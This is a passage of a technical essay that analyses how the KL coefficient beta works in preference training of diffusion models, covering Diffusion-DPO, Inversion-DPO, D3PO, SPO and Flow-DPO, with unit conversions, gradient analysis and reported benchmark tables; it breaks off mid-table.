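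The design is less exact than its motivation. The paper says that the pretrained model, which serves as the reference, produces the inverted paths, so these match the trained model's paths only while the two models remain close. The derivation also replaces each image's log-ratio with a sum of squared differences between the two models' predictions, $\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, which can never be negative. The printed loss falls when the trained model moves away from the reference in any direction on the winner's path and stays near it on the loser's. The paper's description of the pipeline is closer to the reverse, with the model aligning with the winner's noise and diverging from the loser's. The printed loss also has zero gradient at the start of training, when the two models are identical. The method that produced the results presumably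 differs from the printed formula.

Li and colleagues trained SDXL and SD 1.5 on 851,293 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with beta at 2,000. For SDXL they report:

| Model | Noisy images used in training | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL before preference training | none | 0.223 | 0.334 | 6.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO | forward process, one timestep | 0.227 | 0.340 | 6.05 |
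| Inversion-DPO | inversion, one timestep | 0.228 | 0.341 | 6.11 |
| Inversion-DPO | inversion, whole path of 20 steps | 0.228 | 0.340 | 6.08 |
| Inversion-DPO | inversion, whole path of 80 steps | 0.232 | 0.341 | 6.24 |

Li and colleagues compared the two one-timestep rows to isolate the effect of the forward process, and this comparison comes closest to doing so. The gain is 0.001 in both PickScore and CLIP score, which they read as proof that the approximation does real harm. On SD 1.5, the PickScore and aesthetic score don't change, and the full method, which trains along the whole path, adds only 0.01 to the aesthetic score. The larger gain on SDXL appears only with 80 inversion steps and training along the whole path, which changes how much of the path the model is trained on as well as where the noisy images come from.

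Even the small difference is hard to attribute. The Diffusion-DPO scores evidently belong to the released checkpoint, since the model Li and colleagues retrained reached a PickScore of only 0.2245 after 2,000 training steps. Inversion-DPO with 20 inversion steps reached 0.2247 in 1,000 training steps, which they call twice as fast as this weaker baseline. That comparison counts only training steps and doesn't include the time the inversions take. They list the added computation and the unknown effect of inversion errors among the method's limitations.

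Ten people also judged which of two images matched the prompt better, using 500 pairs for each comparison. They preferred Inversion-DPO to Diffusion-DPO 72.67 percent of the time and to plain SDXL 66.53 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these results imply that they would have preferred plain SDXL to Diffusion-DPO about 57 percent of the time, whereas PickScore and CLIP score rank Diffusion-DPO higher. With ten participants, it would be unwise to rely on either ordering.

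Replacing the model's own paths with forward noising only slightly lowers the scores that papers usually report, at least in these results. Li and colleagues did not measure how far either trained model had moved from the reference, so the experiment does not show how the replacement affects beta as a constraint. An ELBO difference can be a very poor estimate of a log-ratio without visibly affecting PickScore, because PickScore depends only on the final images.

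## How D3PO applies the constraint at each denoising step

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind *Automated Filtering*, introduced D3PO in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. D3PO doesn't need forward noising, because it trains on denoising paths that the model has just generated. Each path includes every noisy image along the way, so each step has an exact probability under both models and no ELBO is needed. However, D3PO can't train on a ready-made dataset such as Pick-a-Pic, which contains finished images but no paths.

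D3PO works step by step to save memory. Applying DPO to a whole denoising path would mean storing gradients for 20 to 50 noisy images, at about 6 GB each by the paper's estimate.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Yang and colleagues treat denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. In this setting, an agent observes a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Here the state consists of the current noisy image $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$. The policy, which gives each action its probability, is the model's Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.

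Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The objective, averaged over the states that the trained model visits, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\,[\,Q^*(s,a)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The KL divergence now compares two Gaussians that start from the same $x_t$ and have the same variance, so, as in the ELBO, it depends only on the distance between their means:

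$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} = \lambda_t\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the means that the two models predict for $x_{t-1}$, and $\lambda_t$ is the ELBO weight from before. This quantity is zero where the two networks make the same prediction and positive everywhere else, whereas the difference in denoising errors that Diffusion-DPO uses can be negative.

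Suppose the means are 0.1 standard deviations apart at each of 20 denoising steps. The KL divergence is then $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per step, or 0.1 nats in total. This total is the path KL from the previous section, so the KL between the two models' finished images can't exceed it.

The 0.1 is the distance between the two means across the whole image. SD 1.5 denoises a latent, a compressed version of the picture that has 16,384 numbers for a 512 by 512 image. If the means differed by 0.1 standard deviations in each number, the KL would be 82 nats per step and about 1,640 nats over the path.

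D3PO never computes this KL divergence. Its loss uses the log-ratio of the one action that the model took:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The log-ratio is positive when $x_{t-1}$ is closer to the trained model's mean than to the reference's. At a KL of 0.005 nats per step, actions drawn from the trained model have log-ratios with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times as large. The documentation for verl-omni's *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for related models, describes the same problem with per-step probability ratios. The method keeps the ratios but replaces clipping with a mask based on the KL between the means.

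Both formulas divide by $\sigma_t^2$, so D3PO works only with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Halving the noise scale $\sigma_t$ makes the same gap between the means count four times as much.

### The missing normalizer

The paper gives the solution of the objective as $\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$. These probabilities don't generally add up to one. The proof rewrites the objective as a KL divergence to the right-hand side and sets it to zero, which is possible only if the right-hand side is already a probability distribution. The correct solution divides by a normalizer $Z(s)$, and solving for the value then gives

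$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

In D3PO the normalizer depends on the state, whereas in ordinary DPO it depends only on the prompt and cancels between winner and loser. D3PO starts both paths of a pair from the same noise, so at the first step the states are identical and the normalizer cancels. After that the paths pass through different noisy images, and the difference $\beta\log Z(s^w)-\beta\log Z(s^l)$ remains. This difference measures how much better the winner's prospects already were before the step. D3PO's loss omits it and counts the whole difference in value as the effect of the step.

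For example, suppose that late in denoising, the winner's path has reached a well-composed image and the loser's a badly composed one. From each, the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two next images. Their values are 3.1 and 2.9 for the winner, and 0.1 and −0.1 for the loser. Suppose also that the winner took its worse option (2.9), the loser took its better one (0.1), and beta is 1.

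With the normalizer, each action is weighed only against the alternative in its own state. The optimal model takes the winner's action 45 percent of the time and the loser's 55 percent, which gives a margin of −0.2. D3PO's loss for this pair is lowest at a margin of +2.8. Even if the model always took the winner's action, it would have to cut the loser's action to 6 percent to reach that margin, although the loser's action was the better choice in its state.

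The model can't meet such targets for every pair. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so some combination of a winner's and a loser's action always has a margin of zero or less. On those pairs the sigmoid factor is at least one half, however far the model has moved from the reference.

Omitting the normalizer does little harm at the start of training. All log-ratios are then zero, so the loss raises the probability of every step of the winner and lowers that of every step of the loser with equal strength. Averaged over many pairs, this is an ordinary policy gradient that moves the model towards images that are preferred to its current ones. Steps that don't affect which image wins appear equally often in winners and losers, so their contributions cancel out. The omission does affect where training converges, which is what beta is supposed to control.

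The derivation also has a smaller gap. People judge the two images that were generated, while $Q^*$ is an expected value. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the preference probability. If the values span a range of 1 and the rewards have a variance of 0.1, the bound is 0.41 at 95 percent confidence, which is already wide for a probability. If the values span a range of 5, the bound is 19.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The proof also uses Chebyshev's inequality without squaring the error term, and correcting this raises the 0.41 to 0.64.

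### Every step of the winning path counts as a win

People can compare finished images but not half-denoised ones. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that if one image wins, every step on its path beats the matching step on the other path. They compare this with game-playing programs that give every move of a won game a reward of +1 and every move of a lost game −1. The loss for step $t$ is then

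$$\mathcal L_t(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right]\right).$$

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. For the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", the preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. D3PO rewards the steps that drew the leg badly along with the rest. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same objection, that the order of preference can change along the denoising path.

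The assumption also changes the scale of beta. D3PO lacks Diffusion-DPO's factor $T$, the number of steps, so each step has to account for the full preference. If people prefer the winner with probability $P$, the loss is minimized by a margin of $\frac1\beta\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ at every step, which adds up to $T$ times that over the path. With 20 steps and beta at 0.1, the total equals the margin that minimizes the DPO loss on whole paths with beta at 0.005.

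### Averaging and clipping

The way an implementation combines the 16,384 numbers in a latent could change beta's effect even more. The pseudocode writes each step's probability as the density of a single number, and the paper doesn't specify how to combine them. Adding up their log-probabilities gives the true log-ratio. Averaging them keeps the values in a convenient range but divides the log-ratio by 16,384, so a beta of 0.1 applied to the average is equivalent to a beta of about 0.000006 applied to the true log-ratio.

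Yang and colleagues also mention that one can clip the $Q$ values to keep them within bounds, but they give no range, and the pseudocode contains no clipping. Since the loss represents $Q$ by beta times a log-ratio, clipping would amount to capping the probability ratio. If the cap were 10 percent either side of 1, then at beta = 0.1 the log-sigmoid's input would never exceed about 0.02 in magnitude, and the sigmoid factor would stay between 0.495 and 0.505. Beta would then have almost no influence on when training slows down. The cap would determine that instead, because an action whose ratio lies outside the range contributes no gradient, so the cap would not pull the model back into the range either.

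A value of beta copied from the paper therefore means little without the code that goes with it.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues first replaced human judges with formulas. They trained SD 1.5 on prompts naming 45 common animals, with a preference for smaller image files, larger ones, or higher LAION aesthetic scores. Training ran for 400 epochs of 80 generated images each, with 20 denoising steps and beta at 0.1, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. D3PO received only the ranking of the two images in each pair, but it did nearly as well as its main competitors, DDPO and DPOK, which are reinforcement learning methods that received the scores themselves.

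When the model was fine-tuned to prefer small files, its images lost detail and their backgrounds became plain, so the constraint at beta = 0.1 still allowed large visible changes. The paper doesn't report the KL divergence to the reference or prompt fidelity for these runs.

The remaining experiments used human feedback. For the prompt "1 hand", annotators marked which of 1,000 images per epoch were deformed, and the share of normal hands rose over five epochs. The trained model mostly produced open hands with spread fingers, possibly because it had converged on a pose that was less likely to be marked as deformed. A similar experiment with an anime model reduced the rate of deformed bodies, mostly in the first few epochs. In a third experiment, annotators labelled images from suggestive prompts as safe or unsafe, and after ten epochs the model consistently produced safe images.

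The largest experiment concerned prompt fidelity. In each of ten epochs, 16 people compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts. Five others then judged which model's image best matched the text on 300 prompts:

| Model | CLIP score | ImageReward | Share of human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 30.7 | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred images | 31.0 | 0.08 | 11.0% |
| Reward Weighted (loss weighted by a reward model) | 31.5 | 0.17 | 18.7% |
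| D3PO | 31.9 | 0.27 | 55.7% |

An even split would be 25 percent each, so D3PO's lead is clear. Liang and colleagues later got a much smaller improvement from D3PO when they trained SD 1.5 on 4,000 prompts with PickScore as the judge. The PickScore rose only from 20.53 to 20.76, while DDPO with the same judge reached 21.06.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of beta. Yang and colleagues report a single value, 0.1, for the runs with formulas. They give no value for the runs with human feedback and report no sweep over beta.

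### A new reference every epoch

The human-feedback runs used the model from the end of each epoch as the reference for the next, so beta penalized how far the model moved within an epoch but did not limit how far it moved from the original model. The pseudocode instead copies the reference once, before the first epoch.

The solution of the KL-regularized objective shows what this does. If every epoch reaches its optimum for the same reward, each one multiplies the previous distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $N$ epochs,

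$$p_N(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_0(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(N\,r(c,x)/\beta\big),$$

which is the solution for the original reference with beta divided by $N$.

In the first section's example of three images for "a red cube on a blue sphere", image C, which lacks the sphere, ends up with a probability of 0.109 when beta is 1 and the reference is fixed, however long training lasts. If the reference is replaced each epoch, that probability reaches 0.967 after ten epochs, the same as with a fixed reference and a beta of 0.1. The KL divergence between the models before and after each epoch is never more than 0.075 nats and adds up to 0.40 over the ten epochs, but the final model's KL divergence to the original is 2.79.

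KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the divergences from successive epochs don't add up the way distances do. If each epoch shifts a step's mean by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the KL from the previous epoch is 0.005 nats each time. After ten epochs, the mean is one standard deviation from where it started, and the KL from the original for that step is 0.5 nats, ten times the sum of the ten per-epoch values.

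Training doesn't reach the optimum in every epoch, and human judgments of new images may favor changes in a different direction. Still, with resets, the number of epochs limits drift at least as much as beta does. The models may have stayed usable because training stopped after only five or ten epochs.

### SPO and preferences for single steps

Liang and colleagues' step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) drops the assumption about winning paths. At each step it draws four candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$. A preference model scores them, and the best and worst become the winner and loser. SPO then picks one of the four at random and continues from there. When Liang and colleagues instead always continued from the winner, or always from the loser, PickScore on SD 1.5 fell to 17.87 in one case and 19.36 in the other, both well below the untrained model.

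SPO takes the winner and loser from the same state, so the normalizer cancels at every step. This fixes D3PO's derivation, where the cancellation fails after the first step.

The fix depends on the preference model. Liang and colleagues start from PickScore and train it further on Pick-a-Pic pairs after adding the same noise to both images, assuming that the noise doesn't change which image is preferred. The noisy images therefore still inherit the finished images' labels, but now this happens when the preference model is trained. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) adds that a preference model trained on forward-noised images may inaccurately score the steps a diffusion model actually takes.

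The judge is unreliable at high noise, so Liang and colleagues treat candidates in the noisiest quarter of the process as ties. When they included that quarter, the aesthetic score on SD 1.5 fell from 5.887 to 5.111, below the untrained model's 5.365. Tee and colleagues, in *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025), find that SPO also gives too little weight to the later denoising steps and that its gradient estimates are noisy.

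On SDXL, where SPO takes several denoising steps before comparing the candidates, Liang and colleagues report:

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 21.95 | 5.950 | 53.43 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 6.015 | 59.58 |
| SPO | 23.06 | 6.364 | 55.20 |

SPO leads on aesthetics but loses most of Diffusion-DPO's gain in prompt fidelity. Liang and colleagues attribute this to SPO's design, in which candidates branch off from the same noisy image and share its layout, so comparing them reveals little about whether the right objects are in the right places. Liang and colleagues set beta to 10, a hundred times the value in D3PO, and don't report a sweep either, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to beta.

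## What a value of beta means: units, time weighting and gradient size

D3PO's beta of 0.1 and SPO's of 10 are close together by the standards of this literature. Inversion-DPO used 2,000, the Qwen-Image recipe in verl-omni's *diffusion dpo* documentation uses 100, and SEE-DPO, a later variant, used 4, 0.01 and 0.1. An individual developer, samedii (2024), set beta to 5,000 in a public code snippet, which is 500,000 times the smallest of these values. Much of this spread comes from factors that some formulas show separately and others include in beta, not from differences in how close each model should stay to its reference.

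### Converting one convention into another

The derivation of Diffusion-DPO ends with the product $\beta T\omega_t$ multiplying a difference in denoising errors, but published versions write this product differently. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) keeps the number of steps $T$ and the weight $\omega_t$ as separate factors. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta/2$ and omits both, while *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) uses $\beta$ alone. The factor of one half comes from the Gaussian density, which divides a squared distance by twice the variance; the ELBO weight $\lambda_t$ already contains it. A beta of 2,500 in the *Diffusion-SDPO* formula therefore has the same effect as a beta of 5,000 in the formula with the half.

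As with D3PO, the choice between summing and averaging the squared error over the latent's dimensions makes a far bigger difference. The papers sum it, but training code often takes the mean. A published training script for a text-to-audio model averages the squared error over all the dimensions, compares winner with loser and trained model with reference, and multiplies the result by −0.5 times a beta of 2,000. The pseudocode from Liu and colleagues also multiplies by −0.5 times beta, but it sums the squared error.

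For SD 1.5, whose latent has $4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, a beta of 5,000 in the averaging convention converts as follows:

$$5{,}000\times\tfrac12 = 2{,}500, \qquad \frac{2{,}500}{16{,}384}\approx 0.153, \qquad \frac{0.153}{1{,}000}\approx 0.00015.$$

The first number multiplies the averaged error, and the second multiplies the summed error. The third is the beta that remains when $T = 1{,}000$ appears explicitly in the formula and every weight equals 1. None of the papers reports this conversion, which is calculated from their formulas.

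Replacing the unit weights with the exact weights $\lambda_t$ brings the number closer to the beta of the original objective. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the exact weights add up to about 9.4 over the whole process, whereas the unit weights add up to 1,000. If the model has the same margin in summed error at every step, the nearest equivalent beta with exact weights is $0.153/9.4$, or about 0.016. This figure is rough because SD 1.5 has a somewhat different schedule.

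| Form of the SD 1.5 loss | Beta |
|---|---|
| Averaged error, with the factor of one half | 5,000 |
| Averaged error, without it | 2,500 |
| Summed error, with the factor of one half | 0.31 |
| Summed error, without it | 0.15 |
| Summed error, $T$ written out, every weight 1 | 0.00015 |
| Summed error, $T$ written out, exact ELBO weights | about 0.016 |

The first five rows are the same loss, and the sixth approximately matches it. A setting of 5,000 constrains the model less than its size suggests. At that setting, if people prefer the winner 73 percent of the time, the loss is lowest at an averaged-error margin of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. This is tiny compared with the averaged error of a network that always predicted zero, which would be about 1 because the added noise has a variance of 1. Summed over all dimensions and steps with the exact weights, however, the margin is about 60 nats. For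 the same preference, a language model trained with DPO at beta = 0.1 has a target of 10 nats.

The same beta can mean different things even within one script. SDXL's latent for a 1,024 by 1,024 image has 65,536 numbers, so a beta of 5,000 in the averaging convention puts a coefficient of 0.038 on the summed error, a quarter of the value for SD 1.5. As images get larger, averaging keeps the target for the error per number fixed but lets the target log-ratio of the whole image grow.

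### Time weighting as a beta that varies with noise

As the derivation of Diffusion-DPO showed, using constant weights with a single published beta is equivalent to using the exact weights with a beta that changes from step to step. In the SD 1.5 example, with Ho and colleagues' schedule, that changing beta is about 0.0006 at step 2, rises to about 0.03 around step 350, and is about 0.015 at step 1,000.

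Many newer generators use rectified flow, a form of flow matching, where the curve has a simple formula. Time $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and a noisy image is a straight mixture, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. The network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the clean image to the noise. Rearranging gives $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$. Since $x_t$ is known, an error in the velocity produces an error $(1-t)$ times as large in the noise:

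$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = (1-t)^2\,\lVert v-v_\theta\rVert^2.$$

Liu and colleagues substitute this into the Diffusion-DPO loss and call the result Flow-DPO. Its coefficient on the velocity error is $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$, which is $0.81\beta$ at $t = 0.1$, $0.25\beta$ at $t = 0.5$, and $0.01\beta$ at $t = 0.9$.

They compared this schedule with a constant beta on an internal text-to-video model with a billion parameters. They first trained a reward model, VideoReward, on 182,000 annotated comparisons of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the video matches the prompt). They then used VideoReward to relabel the training pairs and evaluate the results, which they also checked with VBench, an automatic benchmark of video generation. The table shows how often VideoReward scored each trained model above the pretrained one on the VideoGen-Eval prompts,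 along with the VBench quality score.

| Model | Visual quality wins | Motion quality wins | Text alignment wins | VBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.37 |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta(1-t)^2$ | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 81.52 |
| Flow-DPO, constant beta | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 84.19 |

With the derived schedule, the model did very well on looks and motion but badly on following the prompt, and its VBench quality score fell by nearly three points. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning overoptimization that exploits flaws in the reward, and also report visual artifacts. The constant version improved on all three of VideoReward's measures, though its VBench quality score was slightly below the pretrained model's. When text alignment was the only goal, both versions beat the pretrained model, winning 65.5 percent of comparisons with the constant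 beta and 56.0 percent with the derived schedule.

Comparing the constant and time-weighted versions at a single value of beta would be unfair, because $(1-t)^2$ averages one third over the process, which shrinks the whole coefficient. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the text-alignment comparison at several values of beta, and the constant version did better each time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this result when introducing the flow-based preference loss in *ColorFLUX*, their system for colouring old photographs.

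Whether beta is constant over time also depends on what the network predicts. A constant beta on the velocity error is equivalent to a weight of $\beta/(1-t)^2$ on the noise error, which is 100 times beta at $t = 0.9$. Liu and colleagues compare their result to that of Ho and colleagues, who also got their best images by dropping the derived weights.

Their main explanation treats $\beta_t$ as a KL coefficient. They argue that because $\beta_t$ vanishes near pure noise, the model can move far from the reference model and overfits the reward at high noise levels. They also suggest that a varying beta trains the noise levels unevenly. The second explanation fits the gradient better.

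### Beta also multiplies the gradient

Recent papers describe beta differently. Liu and colleagues say it controls how far the model may deviate from the reference. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* calls it an inverse temperature, which sets how sharply the predicted preference responds to the margin. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as controlling the overall strength of preference optimization. All three descriptions have a basis in the loss.

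Let $m$ be the margin in denoising errors for one draw of timestep and noise, $m = -[d_t(x^w)-d_t(x^l)]$, and let $k$ be everything that multiplies it, such as $\beta T\omega_t$ or $\beta/2$. The loss for that draw is $-\log\sigma(km)$, and the chain rule gives a gradient of the same form as in ordinary DPO:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L = -\,k\,\sigma(-km)\,\nabla_\theta m.$$

Beta enters the gradient twice through $k$. Inside the sigmoid it sets the target margin, as before, and in front it scales the whole gradient. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), on a text-to-video model, gives a gradient for its own preference loss with the same factor of beta in front. At the start of training $m = 0$, so the gradient is $-\tfrac{k}{2}\nabla_\theta m$, and a beta ten times smaller makes this first gradient ten times smaller.

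The strength $k\,\sigma(-km)$ depends on the margin as follows, for betas of 5,000, 500 and 50 in the averaging convention:

| Margin in averaged error | Beta 5,000 ($k$ = 2,500) | Beta 500 ($k$ = 250) | Beta 50 ($k$ = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 109 | 12.3 |
| 0.002 | 17 | 94 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 19 | 10.9 |

The largest beta initially gives a gradient ten times as large as the middle one does, but by a margin of 0.002 its gradient is less than a fifth as large. The smallest beta's gradient hardly shrinks over this range, but it starts so small that a short run may never get far. Raising beta strengthens a pair's gradient when $km$ is below about 1.28, the point where the model's implied preference for the winner is 78 percent, and weakens it above that.

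For Flow-DPO, this reverses the usual reading of a small $\beta_t$. Under $\beta(1-t)^2$, a training step at $t = 0.9$, where noise is high, gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under a constant beta. A generator sets the broad layout at high noise and the fine detail at low noise, so the derived schedule mainly trains the later, low-noise stages, which affect how a video looks more than what is in it. That would explain why visual quality rose while text alignment fell. Measuring how far the network's predictions moved at each noise level would show which explanation is right.

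### Very small betas in language models

The best evidence on the second role of beta comes from language models. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using the same learning rate for every beta and five random seeds per setting. The first gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2 percent over a twentyfold range of beta.

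The model hardly changed at the smallest betas, where the KL divergence should have been largest if lowering beta only loosened the constraint. Of the four values in the main comparison, 0.002 led to the largest final divergence, 0.83 nats per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule: training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Writing $\Delta$ for the log-ratio margin, the rule is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$, which gives

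$$\Delta^* = \frac1\beta\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

When beta is at or below $2\tau$, the gradient starts below the tolerance and the model stays at the reference. The margin reached is largest at a beta of about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. In a denser sweep of the same setup, the position of the peak gives a $\tau$ of about 0.0006, so the model would stay at the reference for betas below roughly 0.0012. The fit describes the shape of the curve well, but $\tau$ combines the effects of gradient noise, learning rate decay and run length, and isn't a property of the loss. Training for longer should therefore move the peak towards smaller betas.

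The study also shows why the training loss is a poor guide to choosing beta. DPO's loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product, so a smaller beta with a proportionally larger margin gives the same loss. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on another dataset, UltraFeedback, once with beta at 0.01 and once with beta at 0.02 and half the learning rate. The validation losses were nearly equal, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

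Dividing the loss by beta removes the factor in front. Kruzhilov's version also subtracts a constant, so that the loss starts at zero:

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}, \qquad\text{with derivative } -\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The change does not move the minimum, and under SGD it is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by beta. The experiments support this, since the two losses gave nearly the same results when the learning rates were matched accordingly. The advantage is that beta and the learning rate are separated more cleanly. Kruzhilov does not claim that the change produces better models.

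### How Adam changes the picture

Most large models train with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than SGD. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If every gradient contains the same factor beta, the factor appears above and below the line. Writing each gradient as $\beta h$, Kruzhilov gets the update

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta\,\hat m_h}{\beta\sqrt{\hat v_h}+\varepsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_h}{\sqrt{\hat v_h}+\varepsilon/\beta},$$

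where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_h$ and $\hat v_h$ are running averages of $h$ and $h^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Beta cancels unless it is so small that $\varepsilon/\beta$ matters.

For Qwen3-4B, Kruzhilov estimates that the update falls to half its full size at a beta of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$ early in training, and that this threshold drops as gradients grow. Runs with AdamW are consistent with this estimate, since the model stayed near the reference for all six epochs at betas of $10^{-6}$ and below but clearly learned at 0.001. The usual range for language models, 0.01 to 0.2, is far above the threshold, which helps explain why the effect of beta on gradient size is easy to overlook.

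The threshold for an image model depends on its gradients, but the same formula gives a quick check of whether beta cancels. It does when the norm of the full gradient, divided by the square root of the number of trained weights, is much larger than $\varepsilon$. SD 1.5's denoising network has about 860 million weights, so the halfway point, where that ratio equals $\varepsilon$, is a gradient norm of about 0.0003.

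Adam cancels only a scale factor shared by all recent gradients. It can't undo $\beta(1-t)^2$, because its running averages mix all noise levels, so each training step keeps its relative weight. Beta also doesn't cancel when the loss contains a second term, such as an ordinary denoising loss on the winner, because beta then sets the balance between the two terms.

Adam's rescaling of gradients also weakens the way beta is supposed to keep the model close to the reference. As margins grow, the sigmoid factor shrinks the gradients. If the gradients shrink together across pairs, and slowly enough for Adam's running averages to follow, Adam scales the updates back up. Pairs with small or negative margins still have more weight than pairs with large ones, but the overall slowing that the loss would produce under SGD is partly lost. The learning-rate schedule and the length of the run then have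 more influence on the final model.

Lowering beta at a fixed learning rate and step count therefore raises the target margin and weakens the gradients that move the model towards it. Under SGD, multiplying the learning rate by ten whenever beta falls tenfold keeps the first step the same size. Under Adam, this correction is unnecessary while beta cancels, but becomes necessary when $\varepsilon$ dominates. With either optimizer, a beta sweep is much easier to interpret if it reports how far each model moved from the reference, because an image model that looks unchanged at a low beta may have had too little training.

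### Beta set batch by batch

The best beta also depends on the data. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of pairs. In the first, both responses came from a standard dialogue dataset and were close in quality. In the second, a weaker model's output replaced the losing response, widening the gap. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 on the close pairs lowered the win rate from 42 to 33 percent, whereas raising beta helped on the pairs with a large gap.

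Their method adjusts beta for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average difference in implicit reward between winner and loser, and $M_0$ is a running average of that difference over earlier batches. The base value $\beta_0$ is typically 0.1, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta_0 = 0.1$, a batch whose average is 1 above the running average gets a beta of 0.15. Setting beta separately for each pair made training unstable. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10 percent at several model sizes, but the full method also filters out unusual pairs, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing beta.

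Wu and colleagues intend the higher beta to make updates more cautious on pairs that are easy to tell apart. Whether it does depends on the pair's implicit reward difference. If the difference is 2 at a beta of 0.1, raising beta to 0.15 cuts the gradient strength by 40 percent. If the difference is 0.5, the same change increases the gradient strength by 27 percent. Adam can't remove these differences in gradient strength because beta varies from batch to batch in this method.

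## Why the preference loss does not bound the distance from the reference model

A developer cannot infer from a low loss and a known beta that the trained model lies within a given KL divergence of the reference. This is true of both the DPO loss and its image versions, for four reasons that each apply under different conditions.

### The loss depends only on the margin

In the SD 1.5 example with beta at 5,000, a coefficient of 2,500 multiplies the margin in averaged denoising error. Three very different models can then have the same loss on a pair:

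| Change in the winner's error | Change in the loser's error | Margin | Logit (2,500 times the margin) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0005 | +0.0005 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
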